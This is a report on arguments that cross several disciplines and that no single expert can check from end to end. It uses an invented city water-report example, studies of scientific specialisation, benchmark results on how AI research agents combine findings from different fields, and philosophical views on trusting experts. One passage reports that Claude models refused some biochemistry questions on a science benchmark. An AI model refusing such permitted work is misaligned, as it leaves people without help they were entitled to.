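# Arguments that span several disciplines and that no single expert can check from end to end

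## What kind of argument is beyond the reach of any single expert?

An argument is a group of statements in which some, the premises, support another, the conclusion. An inference is a step from premises to a conclusion. Checking an argument means asking whether its premises are true and its inferences hold. One person can do this for most everyday arguments, but there are some that no single person can check, because their premises and inferences belong to several fields that each take years to learn.

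Arguments that no single expert can check are older than computing. The philosopher Elijah Millgram gives the example of advice on reactor shielding that starts from particle physics, proceeds through chemistry and ends in nuclear engineering. Nguyen (2018) examines his account in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*. AI systems have made the problem more pressing. A model trained on the literature of every field can, in minutes, produce a report that draws on five of them, and then produce a hundred more. The people who would have to check those reports still know only one field each, or perhaps two.

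A *fragment* is a part of an argument that falls within one specialist's expertise. A *seam* is a step where a result from one field is used as a premise in another. An *end-to-end check* examines every premise and inference in an argument, including the seams.

A *defeater* is a fact that stops an argument from supporting its conclusion. Suppose a thermometer under a child's tongue shows 39 degrees and a parent infers a fever. If the child has just drunk hot tea, the inference fails, even though the thermometer did show 39. A defeater need not make any premise false, so someone who checks only the premises can miss it. According to Nguyen, Millgram worries that people lose the ability to recognise defeaters as an argument spans more fields.

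### Too long, too hard or too broad

An expert may be unable to check an argument for several largely unrelated reasons, one of which is length. Any competent engineer could check any one page of a forty-thousand-page safety file, but no engineer has time to read them all. People with the same training can solve this problem by dividing up the pages. They can also check how their parts fit together, because each of them understands the whole subject.

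An argument may also be too hard for an expert to check. Even a ten-page proof can be too difficult for all but a handful of mathematicians in its field. Adding readers of ordinary ability will not help much, because checking such a proof requires a better specialist, or the same specialist with more time.

An argument can span too many fields for any single expert to check, even if it is short and each page is routine work for the right reader. A toxicologist with a free month still cannot judge a claim about pipe corrosion, however good they are at toxicology. Length, difficulty and breadth often occur together, but breadth is the issue here, and it is easiest to see when an argument is short and its parts are fairly easy.

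### An invented example: the water report

Suppose a city asks an AI system whether to change the disinfectant in its drinking water, and the system writes a thirty-page report in favour of the change. The system argues that the present disinfectant reacts with natural matter in the river water to form by-products, which do more harm at higher doses. The alternative would leave less of them, so the change would prevent a certain number of illnesses among residents each year. The alternative would also wear out the pipes somewhat sooner. Since preventing the illnesses is worth more than the added cost of repairs and disinfectant, the city should make the change.

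That makes five fragments, joined by four seams. The table sets out who could vouch for each.

| Part of the water report | What it contributes | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment: by-product chemistry | How much by-product each disinfectant leaves in the water | A water chemist |
| Seam: chemistry to toxicology | Treats the concentration at the treatment works as the dose that people swallow | Nobody on the list |
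| Fragment: toxicology | How harm grows with dose | A toxicologist |
| Seam: toxicology to epidemiology | Applies a relation between dose and harm in laboratory animals to the city's residents | Nobody on the list |
| Fragment: epidemiology | How many illnesses the change would prevent each year | An epidemiologist |
| Seam: epidemiology to economics | Puts the same price on every illness prevented | Nobody on the list |
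| Fragment: pipe corrosion | How much sooner the pipes would wear out | A corrosion engineer |
| Seam: corrosion to economics | Treats faster corrosion as a repair bill and nothing else | Nobody on the list |
| Fragment: economics | Whether the benefits exceed the costs | An economist |

A report on the safety of drinking water may draw on both chemistry and toxicology. The chemist can vouch for the concentration of a contaminant in a water sample, and the toxicologist for what a given dose does to an animal. But the report also assumes that the concentration in the sample tells us the dose a resident gets, which depends on how the water changes in the pipes, how much people drink and whether they boil it first. Neither expert vouches for this assumption, though each might reasonably suppose that the other had dealt with it.

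The city could hire a specialist in exposure, which would help by turning the seam into a fragment with its own expert. But it would also create two new seams, one on each side of that fragment. These would probably be narrower than the old one, but somebody would still have to check them. Specialists also often know something about the neighboring field. How much they know, and whether they use it without being asked, are empirical questions.

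The example could also contain a defeater. Suppose that water treated with the alternative disinfectant draws metal out of the city's older pipes, and that the metal is more harmful than the by-products it replaces. The corrosion engineer knows that water can take up metal and the toxicologist knows that the metal is harmful, but they are asked only about the life of the pipes and about by-products, respectively. Every statement in the five fragments could be true, and every specialist could sign, but the advice would still be bad.

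The city also needs a different kind of argument from those the specialists supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* distinguishes theoretical arguments, which support the truth or probability of a claim, from practical arguments, which support a course of action. The chemist, the toxicologist, the epidemiologist and the engineer each offer a theoretical argument, but the city needs a practical one, which it can get only by combining their results across disciplines.

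### Chains and converging lines

How much damage one bad step does depends on the argument's structure. *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure* (Yu, 2025) sets out the three structures that scholars of argumentation typically recognise. In a serial argument, the conclusion of one step supports the next, and ICAR's *Convergent — Linked — Serial* gives the same definition. In a linked argument, the premises support the conclusion jointly, and in a convergent argument, each premise supports it separately.

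In both serial and linked arguments, one failure can bring down the conclusion, which is what matters for checking. A *chain argument* is therefore any argument in which every step must hold for the conclusion to follow. The water report is a chain argument even though its steps do not form a single line. Three fragments lead one into the next and then into the economics, which also uses the corrosion estimate. If the relation between dose and harm is wrong, the count of illnesses is wrong, and so is the final sum.

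In a *convergent argument*, several separate lines of evidence each support the same conclusion. *Argument Structure And Disciplinary Perspective* (1998) illustrates this with a case against the death penalty that rests on four reasons: no evidence shows that it deters murder, it cannot restore the victim, nobody can undo a mistaken execution, and it signals that brutality is an option for the state. If evidence of deterrence turned up, the case would be weaker, but the other three reasons would still support it. The same paper contrasts this with an argument that needs both of its premises: capital punishment signals that brutality is an option for the state, and brutality must never be an option.

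Taking a premise away to see what support remains is an imperfect way to tell whether premises support a conclusion separately or jointly. Yu gives an example from the logician James Freeman: his swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down, so he has been swimming. The two premises could reasonably be read as separate signs or as a joint one. Yu also objects that such tests assume the premises are true, since a false premise gives no support in any structure. Yu thinks one should be able to work out an argument's structure before judging its premises. If that is right, a city official who cannot assess any of the five fragments may still be able to see that the advice depends on all of them.

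The water report could have been less fragile if, besides reasoning from laboratory doses to illnesses, it had compared illness rates in cities that already use one disinfectant or the other. The claim about health would then have rested on two lines of evidence, and a mistake in the toxicology would not have affected the comparison. An extra field can therefore add support in a convergent argument, but in a chain it adds a fragment and at least one seam, each of which can fail. Real reports mix the two, often with a few converging lines inside a longer chain.

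### How narrow is one expert?

All this would matter less if one person could learn all five fields. The economist Benjamin Jones gives the best-known reason to think that people increasingly cannot. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Jones (2009) observes that knowledge accumulates, so each generation of innovators may have more to learn before reaching the frontier. They can respond by studying for longer or more narrowly. Both responses reduce what one person can do alone and push people into teams. Jones therefore predicts that inventors will be older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work together, and he found all three trends in a large body of data on inventors.

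More recent figures support the claim about team size. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, sampled 47,959 articles from six fields and estimated that team size grew by 37.3% between 2010 and 2022. The average number of authors rose from 2.34 in 2010–2014 to 4.00 in 2023–2025 in engineering, and from 4.19 to 5.87 in medicine. In the years up to 2022, the topics within a single paper became slightly closer, by 0.0144 on a scale from 0 to 1.

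The same study gives much less support to the idea that individual researchers are still narrowing. Nee and colleagues reconstructed the earlier publications of established researchers and found that their breadth was 0.019 higher in 2019–2022 than in 2010–2014, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. That interval is compatible with no change and rules out any large decline. An earlier paper, *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, also suggests that individuals are not narrowing, as its title indicates.

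Neither result shows that people can check more fields than before. A publication record credits each author with all of a paper's topics, so a researcher who joins larger teams may look broader only because their colleagues are more varied. A switch of topic can also be small. The topic-switching study links two papers by the same scientist if they share a reference, and counts a switch when consecutive papers fall into different clusters. A corrosion engineer who moved from one pipe metal to another might well count as having switched.

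In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Hill and colleagues found that the impact of research falls as scientists move further from their earlier work, a pattern they called the "pivot penalty". According to Alnor (2026), in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, they measured this distance by using cosine similarity to compare the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that its author had cited before. The similarity is 1 if the two sets of citations have the same journals in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no journal in common. A lower similarity means a larger pivot, and larger pivots went with fewer citations.

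In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside reviewer of the work under an earlier title praised the data but thought part of the penalty might have other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also questioned using journals in place of fields.

Citations are also an imperfect guide to whether somebody can check an argument. Alnor distinguishes a cognitive and a social way in which concentrating on a topic could bring citations. The researcher masters the literature and knows where its gaps are, and the researcher and the people who matter in the field get to know each other. Only the cognitive part bears on whether somebody can judge an argument. A newcomer might assess a toxicology paper perfectly well and still go uncited by toxicologists. So the pivot penalty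 is evidence that expertise transfers poorly to new topics, but it probably overstates how poorly.

Researchers have good reason to stay within their specialties. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports a 25.7% gain in citation impact for an increase of one standard deviation in specialisation. The gain shrinks over a career, but the study found no stage at which specialising did harm. Nee and colleagues found that one standard deviation more accumulated work in a paper's own subfield went with about 8% more citation impact, while the estimate for breadth was close to zero.

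The literature is mixed. One study that Alnor reviews found that generalist mathematicians outperformed specialists until the Soviet Union collapsed and many new results became available, after which specialists did better. Another study, also in the review, found that the most cited computer scientists work on diverse topics over their careers but in only one or two fields at a time.

Alnor separates specialisation, the share of a researcher's work that falls in a topic, from experience, the amount of it. A professor with 25 papers on heart transplants and 25 on other things is less specialised than a postdoc whose five papers are all on heart transplants, but has far more experience of the subject. Across 992,519 biomedical publications, the team's experience in the topic correlated markedly more strongly with citation impact than its specialisation did. Working in a second field therefore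 does not seem to make researchers worse in the first, but it does take time. Someone may well build up enough experience in two neighbouring fields to vouch for both and for the connection between them, but doing the same for all five fields of the water report would take something like five careers.

Judging by the evidence, experts are narrowly specialized, and it is unclear whether they are still becoming more so.

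 The water report needs only the narrowness.

The obvious step for the city is to assemble a *panel*, a group of specialists from different fields who jointly assess one argument. This panel could include the chemist, the toxicologist, the epidemiologist, the corrosion engineer and the economist. If all five approved the argument, there are two views of what their approval would be worth. On the first, the panel has checked the whole argument. Its members question one another, explain what their figures mean and notice when a colleague has misused them, so together they carry out the end-to-end check that none of them could manage alone. On the second, each member checks one part and trusts the rest. The city then has only *piecewise approval*, which means that a specialist has accepted each fragment in their own field but nobody has examined the four seams between the fragments.

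## How well do AI systems combine findings from different fields?

The better an argument is when it reaches a panel, the fewer errors the panel has to catch. If AI systems almost always combined findings from different fields correctly, the four unexamined connections in the water report would matter little. Researchers were combining findings by searching the literature decades before today's AI systems existed, and the best-known case shows how hard it can be to tell whether findings have been combined well.

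### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small arteries of the fingers clamp shut, stopping blood flow. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil in the diet might help. Swanson, who was not a physician and had no new data, inferred this by combining two bodies of research that did not cite each other.

The pattern is that if A lowers B, and B is too high in people with C, then A may help people with C. Here C is Raynaud's syndrome. A search of the articles on C turns up conditions that go with it, and these are candidates for B. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, Swanson found a few reports that Raynaud's patients have unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. The next search is for articles about B that do not mention C. Some of these reported that dietary fish oil makes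 blood less viscous and red cells more flexible, so fish oil became A. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds another B, platelet clumping, which tends to be high in Raynaud's patients and which a fatty acid in fish oil reduces.

Both halves of this argument could be true and the treatment could still fail. The argument joins them by using a finding about fish oil and blood as a reason to treat a disease of the fingers. Viscous blood might be a by-product of the disease rather than a cause of the attacks. Fish oil might also thin the blood of healthy volunteers but not of these patients, or not enough to matter.

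A trial soon followed, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). In it, 32 patients took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. The researchers measured blood flow in the fingers at several temperatures, down to a water bath at 10 degrees, and timed how long the flow took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the kind that occurs on its own, five of the 11 who took fish oil no longer had an attack when tested at six or twelve weeks, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. The trial found no such benefit in secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease.

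*Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) presented an early report of the trial as support for the method. That is partly fair, but the trial tested the conclusion and not the reasoning behind it. A longer delay before an attack does not show that thinner blood caused the delay, and the trial's stated rationale was that these fatty acids improve how blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood.

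The link between fish oil and relief from Raynaud's is the most celebrated of its kind, but it remains unproven. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) pooled randomised trials of complementary and alternative treatments for Raynaud's, including three of essential fatty acids, and found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement. Most of the trials in the review were poor and predated 1990, so this is weak evidence against fish oil.

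### Finding the material and proposing a link

To do what Swanson did, a system has to find the relevant work in both fields, propose a connection and be right about it. A system can have some of these abilities without the others, and the evidence for each differs a good deal.

AI systems can now find far more material than any person could. Kosmos, an "AI scientist" from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research objective and works for up to twelve hours. Some of its agents (language models that carry out tasks on their own) search and read the literature, while others write and run code to analyse the data. They share results through a common store, which Kosmos uses to choose the next tasks. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system read an average of 1,500 papers and executed an average of 42,000 lines of code per run, on subjects from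 solar cells to the genetics of diabetes.

An AI agent can read many sources and still not cover a subject fully. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 research agents, which gather sources and write long reports, on 144 questions from 24 domains. To build the marking scheme, an automated process arranged Wikipedia content into trees of related concepts and turned each relation into an item that a good report should cover. This gave 44,102 items, or about 300 per question. The overall score is the geometric mean of breadth across the main directions of research and depth along chains of related knowledge, so an agent cannot make up for shallow treatment by touching on everything. The best agent scored 57.04%. The agents see only the question, and a careful human author might also leave out many of the 300 items, so the score is more useful for comparing agents than for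 measuring what they miss.

Programs can easily propose links between findings, perhaps too easily. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's and ranked the list by the number of shared connections. Fish oil came 1,025th. A subtler statistical measure ranked it 1,512th. The same paper notes that Swanson had not worked from an open-ended list like this. Anyone starting at the top would have had to rule out more than a thousand other ideas before reaching fish oil.

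Language models can consider what two papers are about, whereas that program could only count connections. *IDRBench* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they do this. Human annotators collected 335 papers that combined disciplines and identified the earlier papers whose ideas each one had combined. Ten models then judged, from the titles and abstracts of two papers, whether combining them was a promising idea. For every pair that had actually been combined, there were about ten random pairs from different disciplines.

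Gemini 2.0 Flash, given three worked examples, accepted nearly all the real pairs but also around 58% of the random ones. With ten random pairs for every real one, only about one in seven of the combinations it accepted would be real. Three people examined 70 random pairs and judged 5.8% of them plausible, so few of the others it accepted were good combinations that had been overlooked. Other models did much better. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives real and random pairs equal weight, Qwen 2.5 reached 0.860, against 0.434 for Gemini. All ten models tested are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a current model endorses a bad combination, but they show that a model can recognise promising links well and still be poor at rejecting bad ones.

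### Are the links sound?

The best direct evidence comes from the evaluation of Kosmos. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three of its reports and sorted them by whether they rested on a data analysis, on the literature, or on an interpretation that combined the two, which they call synthesis. Expert scientists then marked each statement as supported or refuted. The experts did not see the code or papers behind a statement, so they had to reproduce it with their own analysis or search the literature for support.

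| Type of statement | Share the experts found accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Synthesis statements, which combine sources, were correct less often than data analysis or literature statements, by more than 24 percentage points. The percentages fit 47 correct statements out of 55 for data analysis, 23 of 28 for literature and 11 of 19 for synthesis. With only 19 statements, the 95% interval for synthesis runs from about 36% to 77%. If all the statements were independent, a gap this large between synthesis and the rest would arise by chance about 2% of the time. They are not quite independent, since they come from three reports and one faulty analysis can make several statements wrong. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

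The gap is also between one source and several, not necessarily between one field and several, because a synthesis statement may join an analysis to papers from the same specialty. The faults reported in Kosmos can also occur within a single field. Mitchener and colleagues think the main trouble is that it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and the evaluators found that it made excessively strong claims.

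One of the Kosmos runs contains a fault that seems to lie where findings from different fields were joined. Researchers had found that mice suffered less brain damage when one group of neurons lowered their body temperature, and they gave Kosmos measurements of the chemicals in the animals' brains. Kosmos found that the raw materials of nucleotides had fallen while the finished nucleotides had risen. It combined this with published findings that cold or oxygen-starved cells save energy by recycling nucleotides, and concluded that recycling had increased. The human team had reached the same conclusion in work that was then unpublished.

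Kosmos then ruled out the alternative, that the cells were making nucleotides from scratch, because levels of the finished nucleotides did not correlate with levels of the ingredients for that process. But the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present, not the rates needed to tell whether a pathway had sped up. The measurements and the biochemistry were sound, but the conclusion Kosmos drew from them did not follow, as Mitchener and colleagues themselves point out.

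Kosmos has also had successes. Its makers chose seven of its discoveries to describe. Three reproduced findings by human teams that Kosmos had not read, and four were new. In *When AI Does Science* (2025), other researchers tested three of its hypotheses in radiation biology, in one case by comparing a correlation with those expected from simulated chance data. They found both promise and pitfalls, and recommended auditing its output. In mathematics, software can check an AI system's proof line by line, but Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable automatic way to tell whether a claim by Kosmos is accurate, new and important.

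The most useful test of current models is a set of 1,116 questions about laboratory results in chemistry, biology and materials science. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 28 models. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, with 54.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 53.7%. The 28 models averaged 38.6% on questions within one discipline and 32.0% on questions that spanned two or three.

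The 6.6-point difference may be partly due to crossing disciplines, but the two sets of questions could differ in other ways. The most common error was misreading the figures, which has nothing to do with combining fields. Refusals also counted as wrong answers, and Claude models refused some of the biochemistry questions. When Han and colleagues counted narrower subfields, accuracy was almost the same for questions with one label (39.5%) and two (39.3%), so combining two neighbouring specialties seems to make little difference for these models. Accuracy fell to 32.7% with three labels and 30.5% with four.

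Some of the errors are more relevant to combining findings. Certain answer options paired two statements that were each true on their own but could not both hold in the case at hand. Models tended to assess the statements one at a time and miss the conflict, which is a small example of a single system approving an argument piece by piece.

Web search and code tools helped, though not always. Han and colleagues gave these tools to eleven models and raised the best score to 56.1%. They traced 706 corrected answers to the use of tools, nearly half of them to looking up facts. Another 247 answers went from right to wrong with tools, and in nearly half of those cases the model failed to combine what it found with the original evidence.

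*XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of fields in multi-turn conversations from one to four. Six large models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, succeeded in 38.7% of conversations within one field, 28.1% with two, 26.7% with three and 27.1% with four. Nearly all of the decline on this measure comes with the second field, although Gong and colleagues describe the decline as accelerating as fields are added. A stricter score based on matching words does fall slightly faster with each added field.

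Both scores may be misleading. Qwen3-Next-80B, a much smaller open model, succeeded in 89.6% of the single-field conversations, compared with 42.5% for GPT-5.2. The smaller model is unlikely to know twice as much science, so the marking probably rewards a certain style of answer. The models also had no search tools, unlike the systems people would use to write a report.

AI systems retrieve findings from different fields and propose links between them. Many of these links are sound, but all three comparisons indicate that a link is less likely to be right than a statement that rests on one source. None of the comparisons separates the effect of crossing between fields from everything else that makes a question hard, and nobody has yet measured how much of the shortfall it causes.

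### Who marks an answer that spans two fields?

These scores are only as reliable as the marking, and the markers face the same problem as the city's panel, since no one marker can check an entire argument that spans several fields. Most benchmarks avoid this problem by having experts decide beforehand what a correct answer must contain.

| Evaluation | Who supplied the material | What decides the mark |
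|---|---|---|
| Mitchener and colleagues | Kosmos wrote the statements | Expert scientists, one statement at a time |
| Han and colleagues | Researchers with advanced degrees or studying for a doctorate | A language model compares the final answer with an answer key |
| Gong and colleagues | Language models, with human checks | Automatic comparison with reference answers |
| Shen and colleagues | Human annotators chose the real pairs; a program drew the random ones | Whether the model told the real pairs from the random ones |
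| Huang and colleagues | An automated process working from Wikipedia | How many of the listed items the report covers |

With an answer key, someone who knows no chemistry can mark a chemistry question. Han and colleagues had at least two experts "in the relevant domain" check each question, which leaves unclear which domain is relevant when a question spans two. Gong and colleagues had three language models answer each question and deleted the questions on which the answers differed widely. This removes unclear questions but keeps any that all three models get wrong in the same way.

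Long reports have no single right answer, so graders usually work from a rubric, a list of what a good report should contain. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) compares recent benchmarks and finds that in most of them experts write the rubric and a language model applies it. GDPval instead has people compare the AI system's work with an expert's.

The largest collection, ResearchQA, has 21,400 questions from 75 fields. Its rubrics average about 7.5 items and draw on survey articles by experts, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The same paper says DeepResearch Bench has 100 tasks in 22 domains and compares each AI system's report with a reference report by an expert. But *ResearchRubrics* (2025) says language models wrote both the reference reports and the rubrics for specialised subjects, and criticises the benchmark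 for this. If so, the scores partly measure how closely one AI system's report resembles another's.

Even a rubric written by experts covers only what they thought to include, and each has a specialty. A water chemist and a toxicologist could each draw up an excellent list of criteria for the water report, and both could leave out how the chemistry and toxicology fit together. A report that combined the two incorrectly could then score full marks.

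Human graders can say when they lack the expertise to judge a claim. Shen and colleagues asked six experts from different backgrounds to rate 60 research ideas by Gemini 2.0 Flash and to state how confident they were in each rating. The ratings were favourable on the whole. In the Kosmos evaluation, experts could at first answer "unsure", and the organisers then checked whether the expert could not do the analysis or the statement was unclear. Both methods help identify ratings that deserve less weight, but they don't give graders the knowledge they lack.

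The 79.4% accuracy figure also applies only to individual statements. Each discovery in a Kosmos report is a narrative of about 25 claims drawn from eight or nine separate agent runs, and the figure does not measure how many of these narratives were right from beginning to end.

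## Can it be reasonable to rely on an argument that nobody has followed in full?

If the city changes its disinfectant because five specialists approved the report, it will be acting on an argument that nobody has followed in full. Philosophers disagree about whether this can be reasonable. Hardly any deny that people have to trust experts, but they disagree about whether that trust covers only what specialists say about their own field or also what someone in another field then does with it.

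### Knowledge that no one person has

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the classic defence of relying on evidence that other people hold. Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer, though few have seen the studies and fewer could judge them. Hardwig argues that a layperson believes a claim rationally if a researcher has good evidence for it and the layperson has good reason to think that the researcher has done the necessary work, even if the layperson can't understand the evidence. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

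The layperson's reason is odd because it is evidence about the researcher. Hardwig denies that it is also evidence for the claim. The case for the claim is no stronger after the layperson hears of it than before, so a chain of people who trust one another has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how readily a beam of high-energy light produces short-lived "charmed" particles. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five regional groups then went through more than two million pictures to find 47 relevant events. One group spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

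Hardwig reduces such cases to a pattern with five people, A to E, and four claims, m, n, o and p:

- A knows m.
- B knows n.
- C knows that A knows m, and also knows that if m is true, then o is true.
- D knows that B knows n and that C knows o, and also knows that if n and o are true, then p is true.
- E knows that D knows p.

Suppose there is no other way to find out p, and nobody examines anyone else's evidence. Does anybody know p? One answer is that D and E do, which means a person can know something without having the evidence for it. Another is that only the group knows p, so D may say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader, but suggests that the second answer may be easier to accept because it keeps the old idea that whoever knows something has the evidence for it. One could also deny that anyone knows p, but then much of science would not be knowledge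 either. In a later article, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that such knowledge depends on colleagues' character as well as their competence.

For the water report, the important part of Hardwig's pattern is what C and D know for themselves. C takes m from A but also knows that if m is true, then o is true, which links the two findings. Let m be the concentration of by-products at the treatment works and o the dose that residents swallow. Nobody on the city's panel knows that the dose follows from the concentration. Without that link, D and E do not know p, and neither does the group. Hardwig's pattern gives good reason to think that people can know the conclusion of an argument that no one has followed in full, so long as somebody understands each step. It does not support an argument with steps that nobody understands.

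A defeater can undermine an argument even when each step is known to at least one expert. Outside mathematics, C will rarely know that o always follows from m. C usually knows something more like "if m, then o, unless something unusual is going on". A may know that something unusual is going on without realizing that it matters to C's inference. The metal in the city's older pipes is a defeater of this sort. If a group knows whatever its members could work out by pooling their knowledge, the city's panel knows enough to reject the advice that all its members have signed.

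Hardwig also says that laypeople may raise objections, and an expert may even concede a point, but laypeople should let the expert judge whether an objection is any good. This is sensible within a field, but where two fields meet, each specialist is an expert in one and a layperson in the other. A toxicologist who wonders about the concentration figure might ask the chemist, who correctly replies that it is right. They have both followed Hardwig's rule, but neither has asked whether people swallow that dose.

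On the whole, the physicists' paper was an easier case than a thirty-page report that crosses five fields. A few of the physicists drafted it, and the team then met to argue about how it had analysed the data. They could do this because all 99 were experimental physicists, though with different specialities. None of them could have done the work alone, mostly because there was so much of it. Breadth added some difficulty, since none of them could have made the changes to theory that the results might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

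### Does overlap carry a check along the chain?

In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) gives a more optimistic account of how scientists can hold a common opinion about science when each understands only a tiny part of it. He argues that their competences overlap. Scientists can usually judge some work in neighbouring fields, and the scientists in those fields can judge work a little further away, so chains of overlapping neighbourhoods cover the whole of science. Each scientist endorses distant work "at second hand", by relying on the people in between.

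Polanyi compares research to a large jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a share of the pieces away to work on alone, they will get almost nowhere, since few of the pieces in any one share fit together. They do much better working on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that everyone can respond when somebody fits a piece. The optimist hopes a panel will work much like this. But it is fairly easy to see whether a jigsaw piece fits, and harder to see whether a number is the right one for a calculation. A toxicologist can put a concentration in micrograms per litre into a formula even if it isn't the concentration in what people drink.

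In Polanyi's account, these chains carry agreement about scientific merit, meaning whether work is plausible, accurate, important and original enough to deserve publication or a grant. Standards can spread in this way "from astronomy to medicine". An economist who trusts epidemiologists, who trust toxicologists, who trust chemists, has some reason to think that the chemistry is respectable. But that is a judgement about fields and the people in them, and it does not show the economist whether the report has used this particular piece of chemistry correctly.

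Polanyi describes how experts can reject an argument without finding the faulty step, because its conclusion conflicts with what they already know. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments in which hydrogen atoms seemed to release astonishing amounts of energy when they struck a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find nothing wrong with the experiments, but they didn't believe the result and ignored it. He thinks they lost nothing by doing so. This kind of check works only for surprising conclusions. If an argument concluded that changing the disinfectant would slightly reduce illness, nobody would be surprised, whether or not it was correct.

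Overlap between fields can help to check a particular argument, which is more than Polanyi asked of it, but it does not provide an end-to-end check. Suppose that for each of the four seams in the water report, somebody understands both sides. Those people could examine every seam, find nothing wrong, and still miss the defeater about metal in the pipes. That defeater involves corrosion and toxicology, and five fields make ten pairs, of which the report joins only four, not including this one. Overlap along a chain is enough only if trouble between fields is limited to those that the argument joins directly.

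The best-known image of overlap comes from a 1969 essay by the psychologist Donald Campbell on what he called the fish-scale model of omniscience. He argued that nobody can know everything, but narrow specialities could together cover everything if they overlapped like the scales of a fish. He thought loyalty to disciplines prevented this. CASTAC's *Academography and Disciplinary Ethnocentrism*, a post on an anthropology blog, quotes his complaint that academics produce "a redundant piling up of highly similar specialties leaving interdisciplinary gaps".

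So Polanyi described how he thought science worked, while Campbell described how it should be arranged. If Campbell was right about the gaps, then overlap is greatest within a discipline, where an argument needs it least, and smallest at the borders that a report like the city's has to cross. Hodgson (2022), in *Donald T. Campbell on the institutions of scientific knowledge*, explains that Campbell wanted focused specialities that happen to lie across a disciplinary boundary, rather than for everybody to become a generalist. The exposure specialist the city might hire is one example. Such people can check the part of an argument where two disciplines meet, but somebody first has to notice the gap and train them for it, which takes years.

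### Three problems from *The Great Endarkenment*

Elijah Millgram's book *The Great Endarkenment* (2015) is the best-known statement of the pessimistic view. Lumsden and Ulatowski explain its title in *Casting Light upon the Great Endarkenment*. Enlightenment thinkers wanted people to think for themselves and not defer to religious authority, but their success produced so much knowledge that everyone now has to defer again, to specialists. Millgram calls the present degree of division "hyperspecialization". Fields differ in their vocabulary, standards and priorities, and in what they count as a good argument.

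One of his problems is how to recognise an expert. An expert in toxicology is somebody who produces good toxicological arguments, and it seems to take a toxicologist to know which ones are good. It may not even be clear which kind of expert to consult. Lumsden and Ulatowski imagine asking whether Auckland's Sky Tower would survive a magnitude 8.5 earthquake, without knowing whether to ask a geophysicist, a geologist or a structural engineer. If a panel leaves out a relevant field, its members may have no way to notice.

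Delegation is another problem, because people who hand over part of their thinking may be relying on someone who reasons differently. Millgram says that specialists in other fields are like "logical aliens". *Are you Serious?* (Millgram 2018) gives an example from the humanities. An argument that philosophers find elegant and compelling can look roundabout and fragile to historians, and a case that historians find decisive can look to philosophers like a pile of evidence. In this report's terms, philosophers like chain arguments and historians like convergent ones.

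When a result passes from one field to another, people tend to lose track of the standard of evidence behind it. Specialists in one field may call a finding established when several rough indications agree, and those in the next may use it as though it were exact. The specialists who borrow the finding know what "established" means in their own field and may have no reason to ask what it means in the other.

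The remaining problem is defeaters, the conditions under which a result doesn't hold. Nguyen quotes Millgram's principle that confidence in a conclusion "should not outrun your ability to catch problems and bugs in your argument". People who import a result from another field usually cannot catch its bugs, so they should have little confidence in what they build on it. Nguyen gives the example of a broomstick exercise that a physical therapist recommends for stiff shoulders. It works, so the patient teaches it to friends. But it only helps with stiffness from hunching over a laptop, not from a car accident, and it makes things worse for people with one rare kind of trapped nerve. The therapist would have asked about these things, but the patient received true advice without the conditions attached to it.

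Part of the purpose of such advice is to leave out the conditions. On Millgram's theory, as Lumsden and Ulatowski describe it, to say that someone ought to do something is to say that a good argument for it exists, without giving the argument. Somebody who wants cash ought to use the nearby cash machine, unless a shady character is hanging around it or some other exception applies, and there are too many exceptions to keep in mind. When an engineer tells a reactor designer "you ought to use this shielding", the designer does not have to learn particle physics, but also cannot see which circumstances would make the advice wrong.

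Millgram's principle, taken strictly, seems to rule out too much. Aircraft depend on aerodynamics, metallurgy and the chemistry of combustion, and no one person controls all the defeaters, yet boarding an aircraft is not foolish. Either people manage defeaters across fields better than the principle suggests, or they can have grounds for confidence other than being able to find the errors themselves.

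### Tests, trust and black boxes

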